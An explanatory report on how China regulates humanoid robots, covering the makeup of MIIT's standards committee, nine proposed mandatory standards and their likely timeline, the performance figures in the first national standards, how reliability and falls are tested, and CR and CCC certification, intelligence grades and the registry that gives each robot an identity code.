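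Thirty-five members work for commercial companies, including UBTech, Xiaomi, Huawei and the carmaker XPeng. Five more work for regional innovation centres set up as companies, and together these 40 make up just over half of the members. Fourteen members are from universities, and most of the rest work for research institutes and government bodies. Some of the companies, such as China Southern Power Grid and the retailer JD.com, are likely to buy robots as well as help write the rules for them. No member works for a hospital, a care home, a consumer group, a trade union or an insurer. SAMR, which would have to deal with unsafe products, also has no seat.

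MIIT planned for the committee to propose and draft industry standards, which are voluntary. Much of the coverage suggests a broader remit. TechNode, for example, described a body that would oversee national standards. The committee can still influence national rules because its members help draft them. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports that UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the proposed mandatory standard on ethics.

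It makes sense to involve robot makers in drafting standards, because they know how their robots fail and own most of the machines and test data. Without them, a committee could easily require a test that no laboratory can run. E Lei, who is responsible for standards at the Beijing innovation centre, told Beijing Daily in November 2026 that officials wanted leading companies and research institutes to give guidance before mass production. Drafters settled the figures in the first national standards through repeated discussions with large makers, start-ups and users.

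E's centre led the drafting of the motion-control standard, which will apply to the Tiangong robots the centre builds. In the same interview, E described the standard's figures as minimum requirements. He also said that a robot that updated its sense of its own posture less often than the standard requires could barely move. A minimum that every working robot already meets is useful for comparing products, but it won't remove a dangerous robot from the market.

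Rivalry between the makers offers some protection, because Unitree has little reason to accept a rule that happens to suit AgiBot's hardware, and engineers from competing companies are good at spotting each other's weak tests. It helps less with requirements that would raise costs for all of them, such as brakes on every joint or a long series of fall tests. The companies share an interest in keeping those requirements low, and no one taking part has the job of asking for stricter ones on behalf of the people who might be hurt.

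None of this proves that makers have weakened a safety rule, and standards committees in other countries also depend on engineers from industry. It is more unusual for the chairman to come from a ministry responsible for the industry's growth. The separate approval process for mandatory standards is a partial check, but SAMR would review the text only after the main technical choices had been made. Giving hospitals, care homes and independent test laboratories seats on the committee would bring in other interests earlier. MIIT could also publish the comments it receives and the drafters' reasons for rejecting them, so that outsiders could see whether a company had persuaded the drafters to lower a required figure.

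### The nine proposed mandatory standards

On 2 December 2026 MIIT took the first public step towards binding rules for humanoids by seeking comments on nine projects for mandatory national standards, in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). Three are titled *Humanoid robots: Electrical safety requirements*, *Humanoid robots: Mechanical safety requirements* and *Humanoid robots: Ethical design requirements*. Stan gives the subjects of the other six. The right-hand column below is inferred from each subject, except for ethical design, whose planned content MIIT has described.

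| Subject | Problem it would probably address |
|---|---|
| Electrical safety | Electric shock, overheating and fire |
| Mechanical safety | Crushing, impact and perhaps falls |
| Chargers | Shock or fire while the robot charges |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Interference that disturbs the robot's sensors or controls, or other equipment nearby |
| Cryptography | Outsiders reading the robot's data or sending it commands |
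| Sensitive personal data | Misuse of images, voices and biometric data |
| Data recording | Too little evidence of what a robot did before an accident |
| Whole-machine management | Losing track of a robot between manufacture and scrapping |
| Ethical design | Emotional dependence, unwanted intimate contact and unclear responsibility |

These nine items are proposals to write standards, so no maker has to comply with them yet. MIIT is still seeking comments on whether to approve the projects. Some news reports refer to a "draft standard", which makes the rules sound closer to taking effect than they are.

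The rules would still change a great deal if MIIT completed the list. The national standards due in April 2027 are voluntary, but a maker could not legally sell a humanoid that failed a mandatory standard on the list. The list also covers several measures that officials requested without thresholds in the June deployment programme, including black boxes and lifelong identity records. A mandatory standard could specify what a black box must record and for how long.

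The most obvious omission is a standard on balance and safe stopping. The drafters could put both under mechanical safety, the natural place for a test of what a humanoid does when it loses power. Learned control is harder to place because none of the nine subjects clearly covers a robot that has sound wiring, smooth edges and encrypted data but misreads a scene and pours hot water on someone's hand. The comment period is a chance to raise this, but it lasts only seven days, from 3 to 9 December. MIIT allowed 30 days for comments on its non-binding August guide.

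### How long it will take

A mandatory standard has to pass through several hands before it binds anyone:

1. MIIT considers the comments and submits the projects to the Standardization Administration of China, the part of SAMR that manages national standards.
2. The Standardization Administration reviews them and normally consults the public again, for at least 30 days.
3. It assigns the projects it accepts to the ministry.
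4. MIIT organises the drafting, publishes a full draft for comment, normally for at least 60 days, and has experts review the result. China also notifies the World Trade Organization of drafts that could significantly affect trade.
5. The State Council, or a body it authorises, approves the standard.
6. The Standardization Administration publishes it with a starting date, which gives makers time to change their products.

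The Standardization Administration of China took the third step when it issued *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). It assigned 29 projects for mandatory national standards, including one on the basic safety of AI agents, and told the responsible ministries and committees to consult widely and keep strictly to the schedule. The nine humanoid projects have not reached this step.

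Drafting would probably take 12 to 18 months after that. An automated news summary, AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), gives an 18-month cycle for each of the nine. This is weak evidence by itself, but the first six humanoid standards also took 18 months to draft and approve. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) reported their approval as projects in April 2025. SAMR approved the finished standards 18 months later and allowed a little under six months before they took effect, so the whole process took about two years.

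If the Standardization Administration assigns the nine projects between March and June 2027, the drafts should be ready for approval between March and December 2028. If approval then takes two or three months and makers get six to twelve months to adapt, the standards would take effect between late 2028 and early 2030. At the pace of the first six projects, a standard assigned in spring 2027 would take effect in spring 2029. The nine may finish at different times. Drafters can base a charger standard on rules for other electrical products, but a mechanical standard that covers falls needs a test method that engineers have yet to agree on.

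Many humanoids will reach customers in the meantime. AiSeek reports that China expects to make more than 100,000 in 2026. At that rate, makers would build over 200,000 more by a few months after the earliest date in the range. Mandatory standards restrict what companies may make, sell and import, so they would not automatically require changes to robots already in use. MIIT could bring more of these robots up to standard by asking participants in its deployment programme to meet the draft requirements as soon as the text is stable, and by specifying in the standards which older robots need an upgrade.

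## Testing a robot against the first national humanoid standards

The six recommended standards that SAMR approved in October 2026 will be the main national benchmark for Chinese humanoids until a mandatory standard takes effect. They apply from 1 April 2027 and set figures for how fast a robot can walk, how quickly it corrects its posture and how often it picks things up successfully. Most of the figures that officials and drafters have discussed publicly describe how well the robot works. The clearest exception is a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, though press reports disagree on whether that is a rule or a suggestion.

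### What the six standards cover

Five of the standards form one series, GB/T 48317, *Technical requirements for humanoid robots*. Beijing Daily explained how they fit together with the example of a robot that takes a cup of water from a table to someone sitting two metres away:

- Part 1, general rules, sets the terms and the overall framework for the other parts.
- Part 2, environmental perception, covers seeing the cup and the person.
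- Part 3, decision and planning, covers working out the route and the order of actions.
- Part 4, motion control, covers walking over steadily.
- Part 5, manipulation, covers picking up the cup and handing it over.

The sixth standard is a technical specification for simulation test platforms, the software in which a virtual copy of the robot attempts set tasks.

Readers of a test report need to know which part of the standards it refers to. Economic Information Daily pointed out that Part 4 deals with carrying out a movement and Part 5 with completing a task. A robot can put its hand exactly where the controller told it to and still drop a cup, because the cup was wet or the controller chose the wrong spot.

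The series is also meant to help the industry grow. E Lei of the Beijing innovation centre told Beijing Daily that one basic aim was to make interfaces and protocols compatible. E compared the standards to common screw holes on cars, which save a parts maker from studying every model. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) says Part 2 should also make robots' perception easier to compare. The national robotics standards committee manages Part 2, whose drafters included Unitree, UBTech, Xiaomi and Daimon, a maker of touch sensors.

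According to the public description of Part 3, its drafters did not adopt an international standard because no comparable one existed abroad. A foreign buyer therefore has no familiar figure to compare with a Part 3 result.

### The figures and their wording

Chinese standards mark requirements with the verb *ying* ("shall") and recommendations with *yi* ("should"). A robot has to meet every requirement to conform to a standard, but it doesn't have to follow the recommendations. If the standard's legal status is only "recommended", even its requirements don't bind a company unless something else, such as a contract, makes the standard binding.

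The table gives the figures and wording from Beijing Daily's interview with E.

| What the tester measures | Figure | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s | "Suggested" maximum, but also a "red line" |
| Top stable walking speed, level ground, no load | At least 1 m/s | A minimum, with no "shall" or "should" |
| Updates on the state of the robot's own body | At least 200 a second (200 Hz) | A minimum, with no "shall" or "should" |
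| Time to compute a whole-body motion | At most 20 milliseconds | "Shall" |
| Control cycle of each joint | At most 1 millisecond | "Should" |
| Accuracy in extracting and combining information | At least 95% | Described as required |
| One-armed grasps of rigid objects | At least 90% succeed | Described as required |
| One-armed grasps of soft or fragile objects | At least 85% succeed | Described as required |
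| Heavy load moved to a set place | 15 kg or more | "Should" in one passage, "must reach" in another |

The newspaper is a good source for the numbers but doesn't reliably show what the standard requires. It gives two versions of the 15 kg figure, and it joins the two grasping figures with "or" in one passage but lists both as targets in another. If "or" is right, a robot could meet the standard on metal blocks alone. A bakery that wants a robot to handle cakes should ask for the result on soft objects.

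The two walking speeds are compatible because a robot must be able to walk steadily at 1 m/s but should slow to 0.5 m/s near people. The robot takes the 1 m/s test on level ground with empty hands, which is easier than most jobs. The test therefore shows little about how a humanoid would walk in the washing-machine factory while carrying a metal panel that blocks its view and shifts its weight forward.

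At 200 updates a second, the robot gets a new reading of its posture every 5 milliseconds, or about four readings in the time it may take to compute one whole-body motion. Each joint can then make about 20 small adjustments before the next motion arrives.

Computation time matters for balance because a lean keeps growing until the robot responds. In a rough calculation that treats the robot as a weight on top of a 0.9-metre stick, a small lean grows by about 7% in 20 milliseconds, which a controller can correct easily, but nearly doubles in 200 milliseconds. However, a controller that meets the 20-millisecond limit can still compute the wrong step.

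### Whether the 0.5 m/s limit binds

Beijing Daily opened its article by giving the suggested top speed for robots approaching people as 0.5 m/s, about half an adult's strolling pace. In the next sentence, it called that speed a safety red line written into a national standard. A reader could easily take the second description to mean that faster robots will be illegal.

These standards do not make the tests mandatory. Economic Information Daily describes Parts 4 and 5 as recommended, Gasgoo says the same of Part 2, and the trade site RFID World says it of the whole batch. In October, the state broadcaster CCTV reported on a release of 515 national standards and guidance documents. It listed the mandatory standards, including those for pressure cookers and motorcycle batteries, separately from the humanoid standards, which it put in a group of 16 for advanced technology. A maker may therefore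 sell a humanoid that walks up to people at 1 m/s, provided the robot meets the general safety duty in the Product Quality Law.

It is harder to tell whether a company that adopts the standards must keep to the limit, which depends on whether the clause uses "shall" or "should". The word "suggested" points to "should" and is more specific than the figure of speech "red line". But the newspaper was inconsistent about the 15 kg load, so only the clause itself can settle the matter. Until they have read it, buyers should assume that the limit is only advice and write it into their contracts, and makers should design their robots as though it were a requirement.

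A contract would also have to say what "near" means and how to measure the speed. AgiBot's *5.1.2 Locomotion Control*, part of a developer manual for one of its robots, warns that the commanded speed is only a target, which the robot cannot follow precisely. A log of commands for 0.5 m/s is therefore poor evidence of how fast the robot moved. The tester needs to time the robot over a marked distance or track it with external cameras.

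Suppose the contract requires the robot to move at no more than 0.5 m/s whenever a person is within two metres. If it is walking at 1 m/s and slows by 0.5 m/s each second, it covers another 0.75 metres before reaching 0.5 m/s. It would therefore have to detect a stationary person from at least 2.75 metres away, and from farther away if its sensors take time to react or the person is walking towards it. Someone who steps out from behind a rack a metre away is already within the two-metre limit, so the contract also has to specify how quickly the robot must slow down in that case.

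Slowing down for people is a safety function, and it needs a reliability target such as a performance level. None of the figures in E's interview is such a target. The target matters because only sensors and software keep a fast humanoid to the suggested 0.5 m/s near people. The Beijing centre's Tiangong Ultra, for example, won a 100-metre final at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in 8.64 seconds, an average of 11.6 m/s, or about 23 times the suggested speed.

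The limit also applies to walking. A robot standing still can swing a hand much faster than 0.5 m/s, and ISO's limits on contact force suit that hazard better.

### Why a speed limit does not cover falls

A robot releases far more energy when it falls than it carries when it walks. Its kinetic energy while walking is half its mass times the square of its speed. The table compares the two energies for a 70 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor.

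| Event | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot walks into someone at 0.5 m/s | ½ × 70 × 0.5² | 8.75 joules |
| Robot walks into someone at 1 m/s | ½ × 70 × 1² | 35 joules |
| Robot drops a 15 kg load from 1 metre | 15 × 9.81 × 1 | 147 joules |
| Robot falls over | 70 × 9.81 × 0.9 | Up to 618 joules |

The fall can release about 70 times as much energy as the robot has during the slow walk. The robot would need to move at 4.2 m/s, a fast run for most people, to have 618 joules of kinetic energy.

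The figure for the fall is an upper limit, because the centre of mass of a robot lying on its side is still some way above the floor, and the floor usually absorbs much of the impact. But even if only a tenth of the energy reached someone, that would be about 62 joules, or seven times the robot's kinetic energy when it walks at 0.5 m/s.

Slowing down reduces the harm from an ordinary collision. Halving the speed cuts the kinetic energy to a quarter, and the braking distance too if the robot brakes equally hard. It also gives people more time to move out of the way. But when a walking robot falls over, walking at 0.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s removes only 26 of about 653 joules, or 4%.

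A proper fall test would measure how often the robot falls, in which direction, and how hard it hits whatever is next to it. For example, a laboratory could cut the power at many points in the robot's stride with a crash-test dummy standing beside it. The 1 m/s figure is the closest published measure, because a robot that keeps falling would not be walking stably. But it covers only undisturbed walking, and most of the danger comes from disturbances such as a push, a wet patch or someone pressing the stop button.

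### How many trials show that a robot is reliable

Ten trials are too few to show that a robot meets the 90% figure for picking up a metal block, even if it succeeds in nine of them. A robot whose true success rate is only 61% would succeed in at least nine of ten trials about 5% of the time. Engineers often ask for 95% confidence, which means that a robot below the required rate would pass the test no more than 5% of the time.

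The simplest way to show with 95% confidence that a robot is at least 90% reliable is for it to succeed 29 times in a row. A robot that succeeds exactly 90% of the time has a 4.7% chance of doing this (0.9²⁹), which is below the 5% limit. Its chance of 28 successes in a row is 5.2%, so 28 is not enough.

| Success rate to show | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
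| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A good robot can easily fail a short test. One with a true success rate of 95%, well above the minimum, would complete 29 grasps without a failure only about 23% of the time. Its maker would be wise to agree on a longer test that allows some failures. The number of trials and permitted failures must be fixed in advance, because a company that keeps testing until it gets 29 successes in a row will eventually get them even with a much worse robot.

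The arithmetic also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the real work. If a robot picks up the same block from the same spot 29 times, that shows only that it can pick up that block from that spot. This is a particular problem with learned control, where a change of lighting or a shiny surface may cause a failure that repeating the same trial would not reveal. A useful test needs an agreed set of objects, positions and lighting conditions, and some of the objects should be new to the robot.

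A 90% success rate is low for factory work. The battery-connector task in the Beijing Municipal Government's template requires 99%. At one attempt every 15 seconds, a robot that succeeded 90% of the time would fail 24 times an hour. Showing 99% would take 299 successes in a row, or about 75 minutes, which is reasonable to ask of a supplier.

A robot can also meet the minimum in each part and still fall short of it on the whole task. If it extracts information correctly 95% of the time, combines it correctly 95% of the time and grasps successfully 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three steps succeed in only 81% of attempts. This figure is rough, because real errors often occur together and some do not spoil the task, but it is a good reason to test the whole task as well as its parts.

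Success rates are also a poor measure of danger, because a robot can fail to pick up a towel without harming anyone, and one that grips a person's wrist by mistake may have completed the grasp perfectly.

The relevant measure for safety is how often the robot fails dangerously, which takes much longer to test. If dangerous failures occur once in a million hours on average, the chance of seeing none in a test of *T* hours is *e* to the power of −*T*/1,000,000. That chance falls to 5% at about three million hours, which is how much testing a learned controller would need. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours.

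Both results follow from the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb. After a run of trials or hours without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below three divided by the length of the run. At 15 seconds each, 29 grasps take about seven minutes, while three million hours would take one robot 342 years. A laboratory can check the grasping figures in a morning, but it can't run a few sample robots for long enough to establish this level of safety.

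In August 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association circulated a draft standard for testing humanoids' mean time between failures, the average time a robot runs before something goes wrong. The test is feasible, since ten robots running for 12 and a half days without a failure would show an average of at least 1,000 hours. The result would help a factory plan repairs. But the usual measure counts a harmless shutdown the same as a robot falling on someone, so dangerous failures need to be counted separately.

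### What simulation can and cannot show

Simulation looks like a way to avoid the three million hours. According to CCTV, the new specification sets a common platform architecture and common test methods, so that testers can evaluate robots in a credible and repeatable environment. Beijing Daily called this a virtual exam hall, where companies can take the same test at different times and compare their results.

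Repeatability is especially useful after a software update, because the maker can run the new version through the same scenes as the old one and see whether it fails where the old one succeeded. Simulation also allows tests that would be too dangerous with people, such as a child running into the robot's path or a power failure halfway up a staircase. To study falls without breaking many robots in a laboratory, a maker could simulate cutting the power at a thousand points in the robot's stride and map where it lands each time.

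A thousand virtual robots running at ten times normal speed would log three million hours in 12.5 days. However, those hours would show only how the software behaves in the simulation. If the simulated floors are less slippery than real ones, or the simulated people never trip, every run will have the same error, and more runs will not reveal it.

A simulation includes a loose connector, a worn brake or a smear on a camera lens only if a programmer thought to add it. Soft objects and human bodies are also hard to model because they bend and slip in complicated ways. Simulation is therefore more reliable for finding problems that engineers can investigate, such as a robot falling on a child, than for showing that none exist.

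The best way to check a simulation is to repeat a sample of its tests on a real robot. If the virtual robot succeeds in 98% of its grasps and the real one in 88% of the same grasps, the simulation overestimates how well the robot grasps, and the maker should not rely on its other grasping results until it has found the reason. Falls need their own comparison, because a simulation that is accurate for grasping may still be wrong about falls.

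An industry standard for embodied AI, YD/T 6770-2026, already covers testing both in simulation and in real settings. In force since 1 June 2026, it sets out how to prepare the environment, build a library of tasks, run the tests and calculate the results, according to Economic Information Daily. Zhu Jie, a vice-president of AgiBot, said it would allow fairer comparisons between different technical approaches. The tests measure ability, so they can help a buyer choose between robots, but the standard does not set a limit on injuries.

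### The test methods still to come

A figure such as 90% means little unless everyone measures it the same way. Beijing Daily gave the example of parcel sorting, where companies advertise how many items their robots sort per hour but define and calculate that number differently. The same could happen with grasping if one laboratory tests with wooden cubes and another with scissors.

Work on a common test method began two months before SAMR approved the six standards. On 13 August 2026, a meeting in Wuhan's Optics Valley technology district started the drafting of seven national standards on test methods for humanoids, Securities Times reported. The newspaper named four subjects (general rules, perception, decision and planning, and motion control), which match the first four parts of GB/T 48317. Manipulation is presumably among the other three. More than 200 people attended, from companies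 including Unitree, Xiaomi and Galbot and universities including Wuhan University and the University of Bamberg in Germany.

The meeting also launched a working group for Hubei province with 29 member organisations, including the province's institute of measurement and testing. Measurement specialists are useful because they know how to calibrate instruments and check that two laboratories get the same answer. A good first exercise would be to send one robot to several laboratories and compare their results before anyone uses the method to judge a product.

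The new methods will probably arrive after the figures they are meant to test. If they take about two years, as the first six standards did, they will apply from about August 2028, 16 months after the requirements. They could come sooner, since much of the content can draw on existing tests and, according to Xinhua, MIIT's August draft guide includes methods for testing and assessing ability among the standards due by 2028. The guide also calls for a system of capability grades, which would depend on consistent tests too.

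Laboratories can also test walking against an ISO standard. CCTV reported on 1 September 2026 that it is the first international standard for testing how legged robots move, and that Chinese experts led its development. It covers stairs, slopes and obstacles, because a robot that walks well on level ground may do badly on all of them. It also assesses how well the robot perceives its surroundings and makes decisions during a task, such as an inspection or a search for survivors. The standard is closer to real work than the 1 m/s figure, but it still tests performance.

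A buyer does not have to wait for any of this. The appliance factory could agree on its own acceptance test with the supplier:

1. Have the robot carry real panels along the real route, and count every stumble as well as every fall.
2. Have it pick up 59 panels in a row, in varied positions and lighting, to show a success rate of at least 95%.
3. Push a dummy on a trolley out from behind a rack, and use outside cameras to check how soon the robot slows to 0.5 m/s.
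4. Press the stop button at different points in its stride, with a dummy beside it, and record where it lands.
5. Repeat a shorter version of all four tests after each software update.

The fourth test is the most important for the workers and the least conclusive. Even if the robot missed the dummy 29 times in a row, the factory would know only that at least nine stops in ten are likely to be safe. The factory would therefore do better to keep people at least the robot's height away whenever it walks, and to let them closer only when it is standing in a frame that can hold it up.

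## Certifying, grading and registering a robot

An acceptance test at the appliance factory covers one robot on one route, and a maker with hundreds of customers cannot repeat it for each one. The usual substitute is conformity assessment, in which an outside body tests a sample, certifies the model and keeps checking the maker's factory. Chinese makers can already get a voluntary China Robot (CR) certificate for a humanoid. In 2026 MIIT also issued a scale for grading humanoids' intelligence, and its committee opened a registry that gives each robot an identity code. As of early December 2026, a maker could legally sell a humanoid without having it certified, graded or registered.

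### Choosing a scheme

Five government bodies, among them MIIT and the NDRC, established CR certification in 2016. An alliance of testing and certification organisations leads the scheme and released an upgraded version in 2022. The Ministry of Commerce guide says that robots do not need CR certification to enter the market, but that it helps companies compete, win policy support and earn buyers' trust. Foreign companies also want CR certification. *ABB 1st MNC to pursue, secure full CR portfolio certification in China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the multinational ABB aimed to certify more than 120 product types by 2026.

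Subsidies are another reason to pay for testing. Beijing offers up to 500,000 yuan for the first real use of a new robot, and humanoids qualify. The applicant must supply a report from an accredited outside laboratory that covers the figures in the city's product catalogue. The applicant and the user may not own more than 20% of each other, which makes it harder to stage a first use with an affiliated company.

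The report does not have to come from CR testing, and CR has competitors. CAICT's *The first batch of humanoid robots!Leju passed the general ontology test* announced the result of a separate evaluation. ("Ontology" mistranslates the Chinese word for a robot's body.) Because there is more than one evaluation, a buyer who hears that a humanoid has passed a national test should ask which test it was.

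### From sample to certificate

A certificate published by 法奥意威 (2022), a Suzhou company known in English as Fairino, shows how CR works in practice. It covers the FR5, an arm built to work alongside people. A humanoid would go through much the same stages:

1. The maker applies for a named model, and the certifier settles which standards apply. The FR5 certificate lists seven.
2. The maker submits a sample for a type test, in which one robot stands for every robot of that model.
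3. Inspectors visit the factory to check that it can keep building the same product. The certificate gives the address of the factory as well as that of the head office.
4. The certifier issues the certificate. The FR5's runs for five years, from 10 May 2022 to 9 May 2027.
5. The certifier carries out regular surveillance, and the certificate lapses early if the product or the factory no longer passes.

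The main test centres are in Shanghai and Guangzhou. Xinhua visited the Shanghai Robot Industrial Technology Research Institute in July 2026 and described which CR tests are compulsory within the scheme and which are optional. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Subject | Status within CR | A question it might answer for a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety, mechanical and electrical | Required | Can a joint trap a finger, or the casing give a shock? |
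| Electromagnetic compatibility | Required | Does a nearby welding machine disturb the controls? |
| Functional safety | Optional, graded | How reliably does the robot slow down for a person? |
| Information security | Optional, graded | Can an outsider send it commands? |
| Reliability | Optional, graded | How long does it run between faults? |
| Intelligence | Optional, graded | How well does it handle an unfamiliar task? |

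The optional part of certification matters most for a humanoid, because a maker can get a certificate without any grade for functional safety. Some certificates still cover part of it. The FR5's certificate, for example, lists GB/T 16855.1-2018, the Chinese standard for the safety-related parts of control systems. A buyer should look for that number on the certificate and ask which safety functions the laboratory tested and what performance level each one reached. The answers won't cover falls, which still have no agreed test.

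Few humanoids are known to hold CR certificates. Southern Metropolis Daily reported in July 2026 that AgiBot's G2, a two-armed robot on wheels, had received one, and that the company's A2 already had Chinese, European and American certificates. In August, the humanoid innovation centre in Shanghai received its first CR certificate, for its Weilong series, according to Pudong Observer. These reports cover at least three models or series, out of more than 400 models in China. The true number is probably higher, since makers do not have to announce certificates.

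The Shanghai centre's certificate also shows how close certifiers are to their customers. At the same ceremony, the centre and the institute agreed to expand testing capacity, draft standards and develop robot training together. According to SESEC's membership list, Jiang Lei, a deputy chairman of MIIT's humanoid committee, comes from the centre's company. Zheng Junqi, the institute's president, praised a similar partnership with ABB for moving from "compliance" to "co-creation".

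A laboratory needs makers' help to design tests for a new kind of machine, but it will be awkward for the laboratory to fail a partner, especially one that plans to bring it more products. The alliance could ease this worry by publishing how many humanoids fail at the first attempt and why. If none do, the certificate gives buyers very little information.

### Whether a robot needs CCC

China Compulsory Certification (CCC) applies only to the product types in its catalogue. People's Daily reported in June 2026 that the catalogue covered 106 products in 17 categories. Humanoids do not appear to have their own category. Some robots need CCC, according to the Ministry of Commerce guide, but the guide doesn't list which ones, so a maker has to check the whole machine and then its parts against the catalogue.

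A small humanoid sold as a children's toy would probably need CCC, because toys are in the catalogue. The certification regulator revised the toy rules in May 2026, and certifiers have had to use the new version since 1 November. CCC also covers power banks and lithium batteries for portable electronics such as phones and laptops, but probably not the battery pack inside a 66 kg humanoid. An ordinary power adapter supplied with a small robot may need a certificate, while a charging dock designed for one humanoid may not. Because an unlisted robot can still have a listed part, it is worth settling these borderline cases in writing with a designated certifier before production starts.

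Even with the nine mandatory standards that MIIT proposed in December 2026, regulators would have to add humanoids to the catalogue and publish rules for certifying them before CCC could cover them. The electrical and charger standards would be the easiest place to start, because laboratories already run similar tests on household appliances.

The first half of this change has a precedent. Among its robot standards, the Ministry of Commerce guide lists a recommended safety standard for self-balancing scooters, dated 2023, and a mandatory one, dated 2024. Like humanoids, these scooters need power to stay upright.

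If humanoids were added to the catalogue, regulators would probably require third-party certification. CCC has let makers of some products declare conformity themselves, but the regulator has been withdrawing that option. It moved 16 product types, including power tools and car seat belts, to third-party certification (张, 2026, *市场监管总局：CCC认证模式由自我声明调整为第三方认证*).

Third-party certificates also have problems. In 2026 SAMR inspected all 34 designated CCC certifiers, 90 laboratories and 300 voluntary certification bodies. By 18 September certifiers had suspended 108,500 CCC certificates and revoked 44,900, according to National Business Daily. They had also withdrawn more than 4,200 for power banks and lithium batteries that no longer met the requirements. By late October they had revoked more than 50,000, according to 华龙网's *超5万张证书被撤销 市场监管总局对CCC认证各环节持续开展清理整顿* (2026).

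None of these figures is for robots, but they suggest that many Chinese certificates should not have remained valid and that the regulator is willing to act against them. A company that loses a CCC certificate has to stop selling the product. Losing a CR certificate would have milder consequences, because the company would lose only a selling point.

### How a sound certificate can mislead

Even when a certificate is genuine, the robot a buyer receives may be worse than the one tested. A maker can pick its best robot for the laboratory, or switch to a cheaper brake a year later when a price war cuts its margins.

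Factory inspections and surveillance should catch faulty robots, but only if inspectors test enough of them. Suppose 5% of a model's robots have a weak brake and inspectors test one robot a year. They would have about a 23% chance of finding a bad one during the certificate's five years. To have a 95% chance, they would need to test 59 robots. Inspectors should also choose the robots themselves, either by taking them from the warehouse or by buying them from a dealer.

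SAMR has been tightening this part of CCC. Its new rules for electronic toilets and electric blankets put more emphasis on whether products match the certified sample, set out sampling tests in more detail and strengthen surveillance, according to 法治网's *市场监管总局（国家认监委）调整完善电子坐便器、电热毯等产品CCC认证实施要求* (2026). Certifiers have applied them since 1 October 2026. A humanoid is more complicated than an electric blanket and can do more damage, so CR should be at least as strict.

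Software updates pose a harder problem. The FR5 certificate lists the arm's voltage and current but no software version. That is tolerable for an arm that repeats a programmed path, but a new version of a humanoid's learned controller can change how the robot walks, how close it comes to people and how it recovers from a push, even if the hardware stays the same. A humanoid updated every month would run about 60 versions during a five-year certificate, and the laboratory might have tested only the first.

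Retesting the whole robot every month would cost too much, and a rule that demanded it would discourage makers from fixing faults quickly. A workable rule would depend on what the update touches:

- A new voice or screen layout needs only a note in the record.
- A change to the learned controller needs a repeat of the simulated tests and a short series of physical ones, including stops and pushes.
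- A change to a safety function, such as slowing down near people, needs the certifier's approval before release.

Makers can reduce the burden by keeping the safety functions on a separate computer that ordinary updates cannot alter. This works well for a limit on arm speed but less well for balance, because the software that keeps a humanoid upright is usually the software the maker most wants to improve. The certificate should state the version tested, and the robot should be able to display the version it is running.

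The third problem is presenting a certificate for one thing as proof of another. ZeroErr (2025), a maker of robot joints, announced the first CR certificate for a humanoid's integrated joint in September 2025. The certificate helps companies choose parts, but a robot built entirely from certified joints can still fall on someone. A certificate for one model also does not cover another, so the Shanghai centre has to certify its Linglong robots and its robotic hands separately from the Weilong series.

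The same robot can also move to a job that the certifier never considered. AgiBot's G2 inspects tablets and sorts parts in factories, where it works near trained adults. A care home buying one would need to know whether the laboratory had applied GB/T 36530, the standard for personal care robots, or only industrial standards. A certificate based on industrial standards would be poor evidence that the robot is safe beside a patient who cannot move out of its way.

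### What an intelligence grade measures

MIIT's five voluntary industry standards took effect on 16 November 2026, the day they were issued. SJ/T 12355-2026, the one most likely to appear in advertisements, grades a humanoid's intelligence from L0 to L5. According to CNFOL, it covers four areas: perception and cognition, decision-making and learning, carrying out actions, and working with people or other machines.

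A common scale lets a buyer compare robots from different makers and rule out those that cannot do the job. But the scale resembles the levels used for self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving the car does, not how often it crashes.

If someone presses the stop button, a low-graded robot that carries boxes along a marked route on a wide wheeled base will stay where it is, but a high-graded one that walks on two legs and works out its own tasks may topple. Owners will also trust the high-graded robot to work unsupervised, in more places and closer to people, so it will have more chances to hurt someone by mistake.

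Some of the abilities in the scale help with safety, since a robot that recognises people sooner can slow down sooner. But recognition has to be extremely reliable to offer much protection. In a lobby with 1,000 visitors a day, a robot that notices 99% of the people it meets would miss ten of them. To judge safety, a buyer would need to know how often the robot misses a person, in what conditions, and what it does next.

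A single overall grade can also hide a weakness. Grades of 5, 5, 4 and 2 average to 4, even if the 2 is for carrying out actions. Buyers should ask for all four grades. They should also ask which scale the maker used, because "level 3" could mean quite different things on different scales. CR has its own intelligence grades, and a 2025 national standard grades robot vision on three levels. Shanghai Observer's *Shanghai-led standard fills global void in robot vision evaluation* (2025) reports that the vision standard has 19 indicators in five categories, including safety.

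The other four standards are less likely to mislead. Two set common performance indicators and test methods for electric joints and dexterous hands, which should make certificates for these parts easier to compare. Another covers training grounds and includes protective measures for the site. The last covers training data and requires records of where the data came from, which could help investigators work out why a learned controller behaved badly.

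### A registry for each robot

Certificates and grades apply to a robot model, but accidents happen to individual robots, each with its own repairs and updates. On 22 May 2026, MIIT's committee launched a platform in Beijing to track each humanoid from manufacture to scrapping. The committee also released a lifecycle management standard for makers, sellers, service companies, users and recyclers, according to Jiang's *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID*.

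Each robot gets a 29-character code, with two characters for the country, four for the company, six for the model and 17 for the individual robot (Beijing Daily, *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing*, 2026). The committee consulted more than 50 makers and left room in the format for codes that companies were already using.

The table combines the requirements reported by Xinhua and by 陈 (2026), in *2.8万台机器人有“身份证号”了!专家:增强我国机器人产业的国际话语权与竞争力*.

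| Stage | What the lifecycle standard asks for |
|---|---|
| Manufacture | A code before the robot leaves the factory, and quality control throughout production |
| Sale | An entry in the humanoid information system for every robot sold or used in China |
| Use | An immediate recall, and an updated entry, if a defect affects robots of the same kind |
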